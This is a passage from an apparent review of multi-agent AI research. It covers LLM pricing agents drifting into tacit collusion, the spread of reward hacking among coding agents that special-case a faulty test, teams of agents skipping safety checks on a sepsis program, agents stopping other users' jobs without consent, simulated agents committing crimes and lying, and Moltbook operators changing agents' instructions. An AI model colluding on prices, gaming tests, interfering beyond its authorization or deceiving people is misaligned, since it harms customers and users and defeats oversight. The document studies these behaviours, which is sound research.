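They tried this on simulated ducks and geese flying over an 8-by-8 grid.

| Birds | States when flying together | Combined states from flying alone | Emergent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 |

The third column grows so quickly that ten birds took about an hour. Szabo and Teo then skipped that column and counted a state as emergent if interaction had moved the birds far enough from where they would have been without it. They could then simulate 1,024 birds on a much larger grid in about nine hours, and 4,060 of the 4,072 states counted as emergent. The result depends on the cutoff they chose and on which attributes of the birds they compared. Someone still has to decide which emergent states amount to flocking.

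The method needs no theory of redundancy, and running agents alone is closer to a counterfactual test than shuffling old data. But it requires a system that researchers can take apart and rerun, while the practical criterion needs only a record of what happened. The method is also no better than the practical criterion at separating behaviour from instructions. The birds' program contains rules for staying near birds of the same type and matching their speed, yet the resulting flocks still count as emergent.

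The two methods would probably give different results for the worst players of the guessing game. With a target of 203, an agent alone would always be told "too low" and would raise its guess towards 50. Ten mechanical searchers playing together would end up switching between 20 and 21, never reaching the target. No combination of the separate runs contains those guesses, so the subtraction would classify the group's failure as emergent. The practical criterion would give it a strongly negative score because all ten agents do the same thing.

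## Pricing agents: how much depends on the wording of the prompt

Nobody lost anything when the agents in Riedl's guessing game coordinated, but coordination between agents that set prices for competing shops costs customers money. An agreement between rivals to keep prices high is a cartel, which is illegal. But rivals can also keep prices high without an agreement, if each expects the other to match any price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. People who deploy a pricing agent usually ask it only for profit, so if two such agents arrive at high prices, it is hard to say whether anyone asked for high prices.

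### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple learning programs into a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Every potential customer buys from one firm or from neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the fraction of customers who buy from the first is

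e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The first firm's profit per potential customer is this fraction multiplied by p₁ − 1.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Joint-monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

When both firms charge 1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. Their combined profit is highest when both charge 1.92, so a single owner of both firms would choose that price. But two separate owners are each tempted to undercut the other. If A drops its price to 1.66 while B stays at 1.92, A takes many of B's customers and earns 0.41 instead of 0.34.

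Whether this is profitable in the long run depends on how B responds. If B retaliates and both firms end up at 1.47, A loses more than 0.1 in every later round, so one such round outweighs the gain of 0.07. High prices can therefore last if each firm expects the other to retaliate.

Calvano and colleagues' programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation consists of the firms' recent prices. After each round, it updates one entry:

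new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The update includes the value of the next situation, so the program can learn that a price cut earns more now but less later. It usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes tries one at random.

Nobody told the programs to collude or gave them any information about the market, and they could not communicate. They still settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old price. Learning this behaviour took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier.

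The punishment matters because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs produced less than competitive firms would, which raises prices. The programs produced even less when they were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions, so they couldn't have punished anyone. Those programs may simply have failed to learn the best strategy.

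### Two prompts for the same market

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds, because they start with some knowledge of business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last updated August 2026) put two GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 periods at a time. In each period, each agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with the plans and insights it had written the period before. It then wrote new ones and chose a price. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and the researchers did not tell them how demand worked or that their competitor was a computer program.

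Every prompt gave long-run profit as the top priority and asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The researchers then varied the last few lines:

- The *profit prompt* repeated the goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The *undercutting prompt* allowed "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also asked the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident.

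The market was run 21 times with each prompt, and prices were averaged over the last 50 periods. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was about 1.69. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' total profit was close to the maximum.

The remark about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked fresh agents with the profit prompt whether pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20. The remark may instead have changed what the agents focused on. But since the two prompts differ in several phrases, the experiment can't show that the remark caused the difference in behaviour.

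In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 0.27 per potential customer, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. If both firms had steadily charged 1.79, each would have earned about 0.32, so prices must have varied considerably between firms, periods or runs. The much newer model still set high prices, but we don't know whether the wording affects its prices as much, because the researchers did not repeat the undercutting prompt.

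### Replacing an agent's plan

The agents' written plans offer a possible explanation. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. These sentences were more common with the profit prompt. But a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the text of the plans affects the price.

In a method they call *implantation*, they rewound a finished run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence from another run, deleted its insights, and let it choose a price again. One sentence began "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". They did this with three such sentences, for both agents in all 42 runs, at each of periods 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals. They then did the same with four sentences in favour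 of undercutting.

| Implanted sentences | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

This is a counterfactual test that nobody can do with human managers. The researchers deleted the insights in both experiments, but prices moved in opposite directions, so the deletion alone can't explain the results. The plan's content therefore affects the price.

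Fish and colleagues also note that the price-war sentences had less effect on agents with the profit prompt, and take this as a sign that those agents already tended to avoid price wars. That is plausible, but deleting the old plans could produce the same pattern. If the old plans were keeping prices up under one prompt and down under the other, removing them would bring the prices closer together whatever sentence was added. A neutral sentence, such as one about the weather, would have helped separate the two effects.

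The changes are also small. An increase of 0.039 is about 5 percent of the difference between cost and the monopoly price, and the researchers measured only the next price, not the final price the run would have reached. So the experiment shows that concern about price wars can raise prices, but not that it is the main reason they are high.

It also does not show why GPT-4 writes such plans. Fish and colleagues call this an open question, because nobody can reliably trace a model's output to particular documents in its training data. They suggest that models may be learning from public writing on antitrust, including court cases and papers like their own. If so, the records of collusion prosecutions could inadvertently teach models to collude.

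### Do the agents really retaliate?

Whether a price cut would be punished also matters under Calvano and colleagues' standard. Fish and colleagues estimated how much an agent's price depended on its competitor's previous price. When the competitor cut its price by 0.10, agents with the profit prompt lowered theirs by about 0.01 in the next period. Agents with the undercutting prompt responded only about a fifth as much. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, and prices did move in the direction such a scheme predicts.

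The size of the response is less convincing. An agent's price also depended on its own previous price, so the response would build up if the competitor's cut lasted, but only to about 0.02. In the worked example, a response that weak wouldn't deter a price cut. A firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there would bring the other firm's price down by about 0.05, but would still earn about 0.39 a round instead of 0.34.

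These are average responses, and a large price cut might provoke a much stronger one. But the estimates suggest that the agents' plans overstated the danger of a price war. Some of the high price may come from agents that never discovered how much they could gain by undercutting, the kind of mistake that Calvano and colleagues wanted to distinguish from collusion.

### The goal, the phrase, the model or the rival

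The goal clearly matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt's instructions on how far ahead agents should look. They used DeepSeek-R1, a model with publicly available weights. Two patient agents settled on prices 22 percent above the competitive level, while two short-sighted ones priced competitively.

But a weaker instruction of the same kind had no visible effect on GPT-4's prices. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to tell agents always to prefer earlier profit to later profit. In theory this makes collusion harder, since punishment comes later. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future led the model to write more about it, even though the instruction was meant to make it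 less important.

The underlying model matters too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-prompt experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt. The profit prompt again led to significantly higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but in 24 percent of its runs prices were no higher than the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive price. The wording therefore affected prices in both experiments, but both prompts led to high prices only in the original one.

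The consultancy Keystone tested GPT-4o and o3-mini in a market with the same parameters, running each model eight times for 3,000 periods. Prices fell to the competitive level and stayed there. These runs were ten times as long as Fish and colleagues', so high prices may sometimes be only a stage that agents pass through. But Neves and Bussmann, of Brazil's competition authority, found prices above the competitive level with Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*. They report that the outcome also depended on whether the prompts were in English or Portuguese, which seems unlikely to reflect anything about the market itself.

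A firm's price also depends on its rival's instructions, so it can't be predicted from the firm's own prompt alone. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but it still charged more than its rival and earned less.

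Keppo and colleagues tested several other differences between sellers:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
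| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered the high prices, as did adding a fourth or fifth seller. Differences in model size were the exception. The larger model led by setting a high price, and the smaller one followed.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, changed parts of the harness, the code around the model. In their harsher market, the cheapest seller gets all the customers, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. Agents that received the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose one price each period could still keep prices high. Other agents received a summary of their own profits and chose a set of probabilities for different prices, which the program used for 25 or 50 periods. When these agents played each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

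The two set-ups differ in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered. When the two kinds of agent were mixed, the first kind would set a high price, and the agent that chose probabilities would learn to stay just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win back some customers, then raised it again. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost in this way without ever settling, so the result was not simply an average of the two set-ups.

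The wording of the prompt does not account for a fixed percentage of the high price, because a phrase's effect depends on the model, the harness and the rival.

### When a program writes the prompt

The studies described so far used prompts written by people. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model, the optimiser, write part of the prompt. Two GPT-5.2 agents competed in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each. Both received the same basic prompt, which asked them to maximise profit and explore a wide range of prices. They also shared a page of advice, which was empty at first. The optimiser then read the records and revised the advice. Tian repeated this three times, and forbade the optimiser to include specific prices or use the advice to pass secret messages.

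The advice became long and detailed. After the second revision, agents were advised to "ratchet" their prices upward when competitors' prices drifted up. After the third, they were advised to avoid ties, to avoid being the most expensive seller and, if an experiment failed twice, to go back to a price that had worked. Prices became steadier, and each firm's profit came closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The pattern also held in four new markets.

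Tian calls this stable tacit collusion, but total profit did not change significantly, so the optimiser mainly made prices steadier and divided the profit more evenly. The evidence that profits moved closer to the monopoly level is also fairly weak (p = 0.03, with only four training markets). If two sellers follow the advice to avoid being the most expensive, prices should fall.

The set-up also differs substantially from two firms acting independently. Each agent could see only its competitor's prices, but the optimiser read both firms' private records of costs, sales and profits, and gave both the same advice. If two real competitors hired a consultant who worked like this, the arrangement would draw legal scrutiny whatever the advice said.

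Still, the experiment makes the origin of a behaviour harder to trace. People wrote the basic prompt and the optimiser's instructions, and chose which records the optimiser would read, but no person wrote the recommendation to ratchet prices upward. A firm could truthfully say that none of its employees wrote anything about matching a competitor's price increase, even though its prompt included that recommendation.

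### Who answers for the price?

American law focuses on how firms reach a high price. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies only when firms have made an agreement. Donoho (2025), in *Ten Design Guidelines to Mitigate the Risk of AI Pricing Tool Noncompliance*, quotes the rule that "Express collusion violates antitrust law; tacit collusion does not." By this rule, two shops whose agents independently arrive at a price of 1.92 have probably done nothing illegal, although their customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

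In *Old Crime, New Code* (May 2026), Daniel Glad, the US Justice Department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, discussed what would change this. If two competitors give the same model confidential data about their prices or capacity, and each understands that its data will shape the recommendations the other receives, they could have an agreement with the model as its hub, even if they never speak to each other. Sharing a model is not enough by itself, and Glad stressed that courts look for an agreement between the competitors. He contrasted a rental software case that a court had allowed to proceed with two hotel cases that courts had dismissed, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged such an agreement.

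In Glad's view, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system", no matter who wrote the code. Glad said the excuse "The model did it" leads to further questions. Prosecutors have to prove that the conduct was intentional, but not that anyone knew it was a crime. Glad also pointed out that every query to a pricing model leaves a log, so investigators may have more evidence than they would against an old-fashioned cartel.

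This is a warning to firms that share data or use an agent to carry out a scheme. It doesn't obviously apply to the firms in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which shared no confidential data and had no understanding with each other. Glad also said that the speech was not a preview of how the department would bring charges. Schwartz (2026) argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that the law already misses collusion by much simpler software. Online retailers can easily set up programs that copy competitors' prices, and these programs can collude without human agreement or intent, which even an expanded antitrust law would not cover.

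In *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, Asil and Wollmann (2026) consider a language model that messages a competitor's pricing manager to propose collusion and raises its price once the manager accepts. They argue that this would meet the law's requirements for agreement and intent, and that both firms and the manager could be criminally liable. The manager's liability is the easiest to accept, since a person who says yes to a cartel has agreed to it whoever made the offer. Criminal liability for the firm using the model is harder to accept if nobody there asked for the proposal or knew about it.

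European regulators likewise reject the algorithm as an excuse. According to European Commission guidelines quoted by the law firm Linklaters, a pricing practice that is illegal offline will very probably be illegal online too. But that doesn't make tacit collusion illegal. *AI and collusion* (2026), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains that the ban on anti-competitive agreements still requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", but that the CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy the harm without proving that the firms had any understanding with each other. This may be a sensible approach when nobody is to blame, because the CMA doesn't have to establish fault.

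*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) recommends that firms disclose the prompts of their pricing agents and test different wordings before using them. In the paper's small experiment, two Gemini agents chose how much to produce of two products. With a prompt about efficiency, the agents had divided the products between them by the second round, but with a prompt about dominating the competition, they took five rounds to specialise even partly. The CMA similarly advises firms to consider stress-testing their prompts and adding explicit instructions against collusion.

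Testing prompts seems worthwhile, and an explicit instruction to match a competitor's price increases would be useful evidence of what a firm wanted. But a regulator would not have learned much about the firms in these experiments from the prompt alone. The profit prompt looks harmless, but it led to near-monopoly profits with GPT-4 and much weaker effects with DeepSeek-V3.1. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a firm deploys its agent, as well as the prompt and the model. This would still leave out the competitor's agent, which the firm doesn't control and may know nothing about.

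Finding out how a model will set prices requires testing it, because its own answers on the subject can be wrong. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and its answer was no. A shopkeeper could get the same answer, use the same kind of model in good faith, and still overcharge customers.

Garra compared three ways to lower prices. A warning in the prompt reduced prices, but not all the way to the competitive level. When Garra charged the agents the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging, prices under the profit prompt fell close to the competitive level, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant. Adding a third seller that priced at random lowered prices the most. These results come from one model in one simulated market, but they suggest that a regulator might be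 able to make high prices unprofitable without determining which words caused them.

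## Cheating that spreads between agents: testing interaction by random assignment

Two pricing agents react to each other in every round, so it is hard to tell how much either changed the other's behaviour. An experimenter can find out by controlling what one agent does and watching how the other responds. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this on a large scale with agents that write programs, studying a behaviour that the agents' instructions explicitly forbade.

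Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing each design and its main comparisons in writing before starting. The experiments used six models from OpenAI and Anthropic and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. About 80 percent of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

### A test that correct programs fail

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. For example, if the task was to add up a list of numbers, the faulty test might require an answer of 10 for 2, 3 and 4. An agent could cheat by adding a line that outputs 10 whenever the input is that list. The instructions forbade this, along with changing or deleting tests, and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An honest agent could also submit a correct program that failed the faulty test.

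To count the cheats, the researchers used a detection program to flag suspicious code. Language models that weren't told which condition an agent had been in then read every flagged program and a tenth of the others.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the programs their teammates submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct work.

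Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and no agent had seen another's work. The team prompt contained an extra sentence, which explained that the software accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents saw an empty record without the sentence, 4 of 68 did. The extra first-round cheating therefore came from that sentence rather than from belonging to a team.

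### Deciding who sees a cheat

In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. These were live teams, so chance and the agents themselves determined who saw a cheat. Some problems may lead to more cheating, and an agent working on one of them would be more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat regardless of what it saw.

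Vaid therefore also planted records, using code from agents that had cheated, and decided which agents would see them. In experiments with people, researchers choose at random who sees the cheating, so that those who see it are no more inclined to cheat beforehand than those who don't. Copies of a model are easier to compare than people, because they are identical until they read the record. Vaid also used each problem equally often in every condition.

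| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Within each row, the model, the problems and the rule against cheating stay the same, so the differences must come from the record. For gpt-5.6-luna, one cheat added 52 percentage points, a large effect but much smaller than the 90-point difference between the live groups.

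For a language model, however, interacting with a teammate means reading text that the teammate produced. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on having a teammate. Similarly, in Yang's opinion experiments, an impersonal number shifted agents' opinions about as much as a neighbour's view did.

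Vaid expected approval to drive the copying, and it did contribute. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But with neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats still showed the next agents how to pass the faulty test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat.

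### The tendency to copy

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Seeing a cheat therefore matters only if the model already tends to copy, and that tendency comes from training. The cheating can't be divided into a part caused by the record and a part caused by training, just as the lamp's light can't be divided between two switches in series.

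Planting records shows what difference a cheat makes to a particular trained model, but not which part of the training made the model responsive. A model might have learned to reuse any working example it sees, to treat approval as permission, or to give little weight to rules when a test is failing. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to vary the training and keep the record the same, whereas Vaid used released models.

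The effect on later behaviour also depended on text. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. So the cheating carried over mainly through the conversation, and the model itself had not changed.

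### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds.

Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons with planted records, because Vaid chose the first cheater but not who would later have a cheating neighbour, and an agent's own cheating in one round could have led its neighbour to cheat in the next. The effect of warnings is better established, because Vaid decided in which networks the honest agents would post them. Cheating reached only 12 percent in the networks where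 they warned others about the faulty test.

On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so even a planted cheater and a susceptible model were not enough for cheating to spread. Vaid also notes that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and that most of the experiments began with a planted cheat.

Anyone who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have found that it cheated 7 percent of the time, and would have badly underestimated how much a team would cheat. If each agent had an independent 7 percent chance of cheating, a team of 16 would contain at least one cheat 69 percent of the time, and the others might then copy it. But the test that revealed the copying also used one agent at a time, with a planted record of a teammate's cheating. So, as in the naming game, researchers could have anticipated the group's behaviour from tests of single agents, provided those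 tests included such a record.

### Teams that check less

Agents can also stop doing something useful when they join a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

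No program could meet both the safety and cost requirements, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else already costs $1,445 per patient. In one condition, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a manager split it among eight coders, which couldn't message each other.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two.

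Teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They estimated how much of each improvement over the ordinary team remained once they accounted for these three behaviours:

| Set-up | Extra sepsis cases caught | Part the three behaviours don't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
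| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, and the manager had to make it responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file. The document was a statement of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing the work. Using both was the most reliable fix, while the lead alone worked well for only three of the five models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not close the gap, and neither did having the coders review each other's work.

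The researchers chose which teams had a lead, so there is good evidence that naming a lead can help. The explanation in the last column is less secure because the researchers did not choose which teams tested. The language model that identified these behaviours in the transcripts also had each program's results, which may have influenced its output despite instructions to ignore them. On a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

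The coders had no instruction to neglect patients, but the manager gave each of them one part of the program and they mostly kept to it, which left nobody responsible for the whole program. The researchers point out that people often want an agent to stay within its assigned task.

A team's result on one task may not predict its result on another either. Of the five models, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on sepsis but the smallest on the news recommender, where the team scored 3 points below the single agent.

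### One agent for each person

Unlike the sepsis coders, who shared a goal, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) had different users whose requests competed for a limited resource. The paper used 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging code before a deadline. It compared a single coordinator agent acting for everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

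For the computing budget, the researchers scored each group by the value of the jobs it finished, as a share of the best possible result:

| Model | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages | Team that couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents instead interfered with each other, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, though runs with such interference usually scored higher.

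The coordinator differs from a team in two ways: it is a single agent, and it sees every request. Comparing teams that can send messages with teams that can't is therefore a cleaner test of communication. Messages helped in the computing budget setting, but in the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0 percent of the time without them and 69.5 percent with them. Even without messages, agents in the clinic could read shared patient notes.

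The harness contributed to the failures in the group orders. Usually one user had made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Somebody had nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the order, but the harness had delivered it to the model before checkout in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request survived in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent without the rule. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, so the safety lead's success doesn't mean that a leader will fix every team.

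The coordinators' scores show that the models could often handle these tasks, but they don't predict what happens when several copies act separately. Even knowing how often each agent makes a particular choice may not be enough to predict the group's result. Suppose nine agents each choose service A one time in three. About three will usually pick A if they choose independently, but either all nine or none will if they base the choice on the same random number. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with real models by giving the agents in a group either the same number or different ones. In two models, agents made each choice at nearly the same rate whether they shared a number or not, but the groups' results differed markedly.

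### Five towns with the same rules

In a more widely reported experiment, the company Emergence AI put ten agents in each of five simulated towns and let them run the towns for 15 days (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). The towns had the same roles, tools and rules but ran on different models. The researchers counted punches, thefts and arson as crimes. Fortune (2026) and Gizmodo give the crime totals for Grok and Gemini.

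| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 237 |

The Grok town died out within four days. The agents in Claude's town made 58 proposals and cast 98 percent of their votes in favour, but they also told the most confirmed lies, mainly by begging for credits while they still had some.

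The prompts forbade violence but also suggested it. They listed punching among the ways to gain influence, then stated that physical violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" role told a character called Anchor to use "physical confrontations". Every town had these prompts, so they can't explain the differences between towns. But they do make it misleading to say the agents came up with the violence themselves.

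Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each set-up several times with similar broad outcomes, but they report only one run of each and make no statistical claims about which model is better. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, object that one run per model can't distinguish real patterns from chance. The simulation's code is not public, so they rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs. In three runs with identical rules, all using Grok, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and the number of survivors from two to seven. In two further studies, the character Anchor committed 90 percent of all crimes in one and 86 percent in the other, so much of the society's apparent violence came from one character following its role.

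This evidence is about the rebuilt town, which used a newer Grok model and ran for only two or three days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also raised the rewards for crime in those two studies, and were testing a rule-enforcement system they had helped design. But their results show how easily a single run could mislead.

They also cast doubt on one of the original findings. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town but only 0.4 percent in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. But in the mixed town, Anchor, the role most likely to start fights, ran on Gemini, so the Grok average may have fallen partly because it no longer included that role.

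According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the makers think the agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct traits. The Grok log doesn't fit this explanation well, since the first punches came within hours and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. A short trial of the whole town would have revealed the problem, but a test of one agent might not have, because the early violence was largely retaliation.

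### Studying societies of agents

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose treating such groups as a distinct object of science, neither bigger collections of agents nor simulations of people. To count as a society, a group would need four properties:

- members with objectives of their own, which they can pursue even against the group's
- shared rules and some way of governing
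- enough autonomy for the agents to make their own decisions
- a large population whose lasting interactions produce patterns that are not reducible to its members

They say that no existing system has all four. The sepsis team lacks the first because its coders exist only to serve the project. The agents in *Worse Together* have separate objectives, but there are only a few agents. Moltbook, the social network for agents, has many, but there is too little public evidence that they are autonomous.

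The experiments on cheating, safety checks and shared budgets support the practical side of this proposal, since groups repeatedly did things that ordinary tests of one agent would have missed. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) also recommends testing whole populations. But Lee and colleagues make the stronger claim that collective behaviour can't be reliably inferred from individual agents alone, and cite the naming game as evidence. Flint and colleagues, however, predicted how large groups would behave in that game from a table of one agent's responses.

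Their fourth property, that a society's patterns are irreducible to its agents, also assumes something an experiment should test. If a group must have irreducible patterns to count as a society, a researcher who explained those patterns through the agents would have shown that the group was never a society. It would be better to define a society by its size and how often its members interact, and then test whether its patterns are irreducible.

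The requirement of autonomy has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues exclude trading programs that follow fixed strategies, because any collective pattern they produce results from human design choices. But the behaviour of language-model agents also follows from their weights, prompts, code and random draws, though it is much harder to work out. A group of agents can still be worth studying at its own level, as a gas can.

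The paper contains no experiments, but it recommends turning the four properties into quantities that researchers can vary, such as how often a platform audits its agents. Vaid's experiments already do something similar on a small scale by varying how many accepted cheats an agent sees or whether honest neighbours post a warning.

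## Moltbook: telling agents' behaviour from their owners' instructions

On 28 January 2026, a forum called Moltbook opened to AI agents. It works like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Some wrote about being conscious or declared humanity obsolete. Others appeared to be inventing a secret language, or founded Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans and moulting. Screenshots spread quickly, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

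Most posts were much duller. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 230,000 posts from the first 12 days by their main emotion, which was anger in only 63.

There were also early signs that people were behind some of the striking posts. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone, and that its claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Reporters found that a person could use the database to post as any agent. Another researcher found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

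### Who could have prompted a post

Agents usually reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, a free program that keeps a language model running on its owner's machine. Apart from the model's training, at least five things can shape what such an agent posts:

- a personality file called SOUL.md, which the owner can write or leave at its default
- a file of operating rules called AGENTS.md, which covers things like memory and when to ask permission
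- Moltbook's skill file, which explains how to use the site and suggests topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today"
- Moltbook's heartbeat file, a checklist for each visit to the site
- direct prompts from the owner, at any time

The heartbeat file is unusual because the agent downloads a fresh copy from Moltbook's server. Moltbook's operators can therefore change the instructions of other people's agents (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026).

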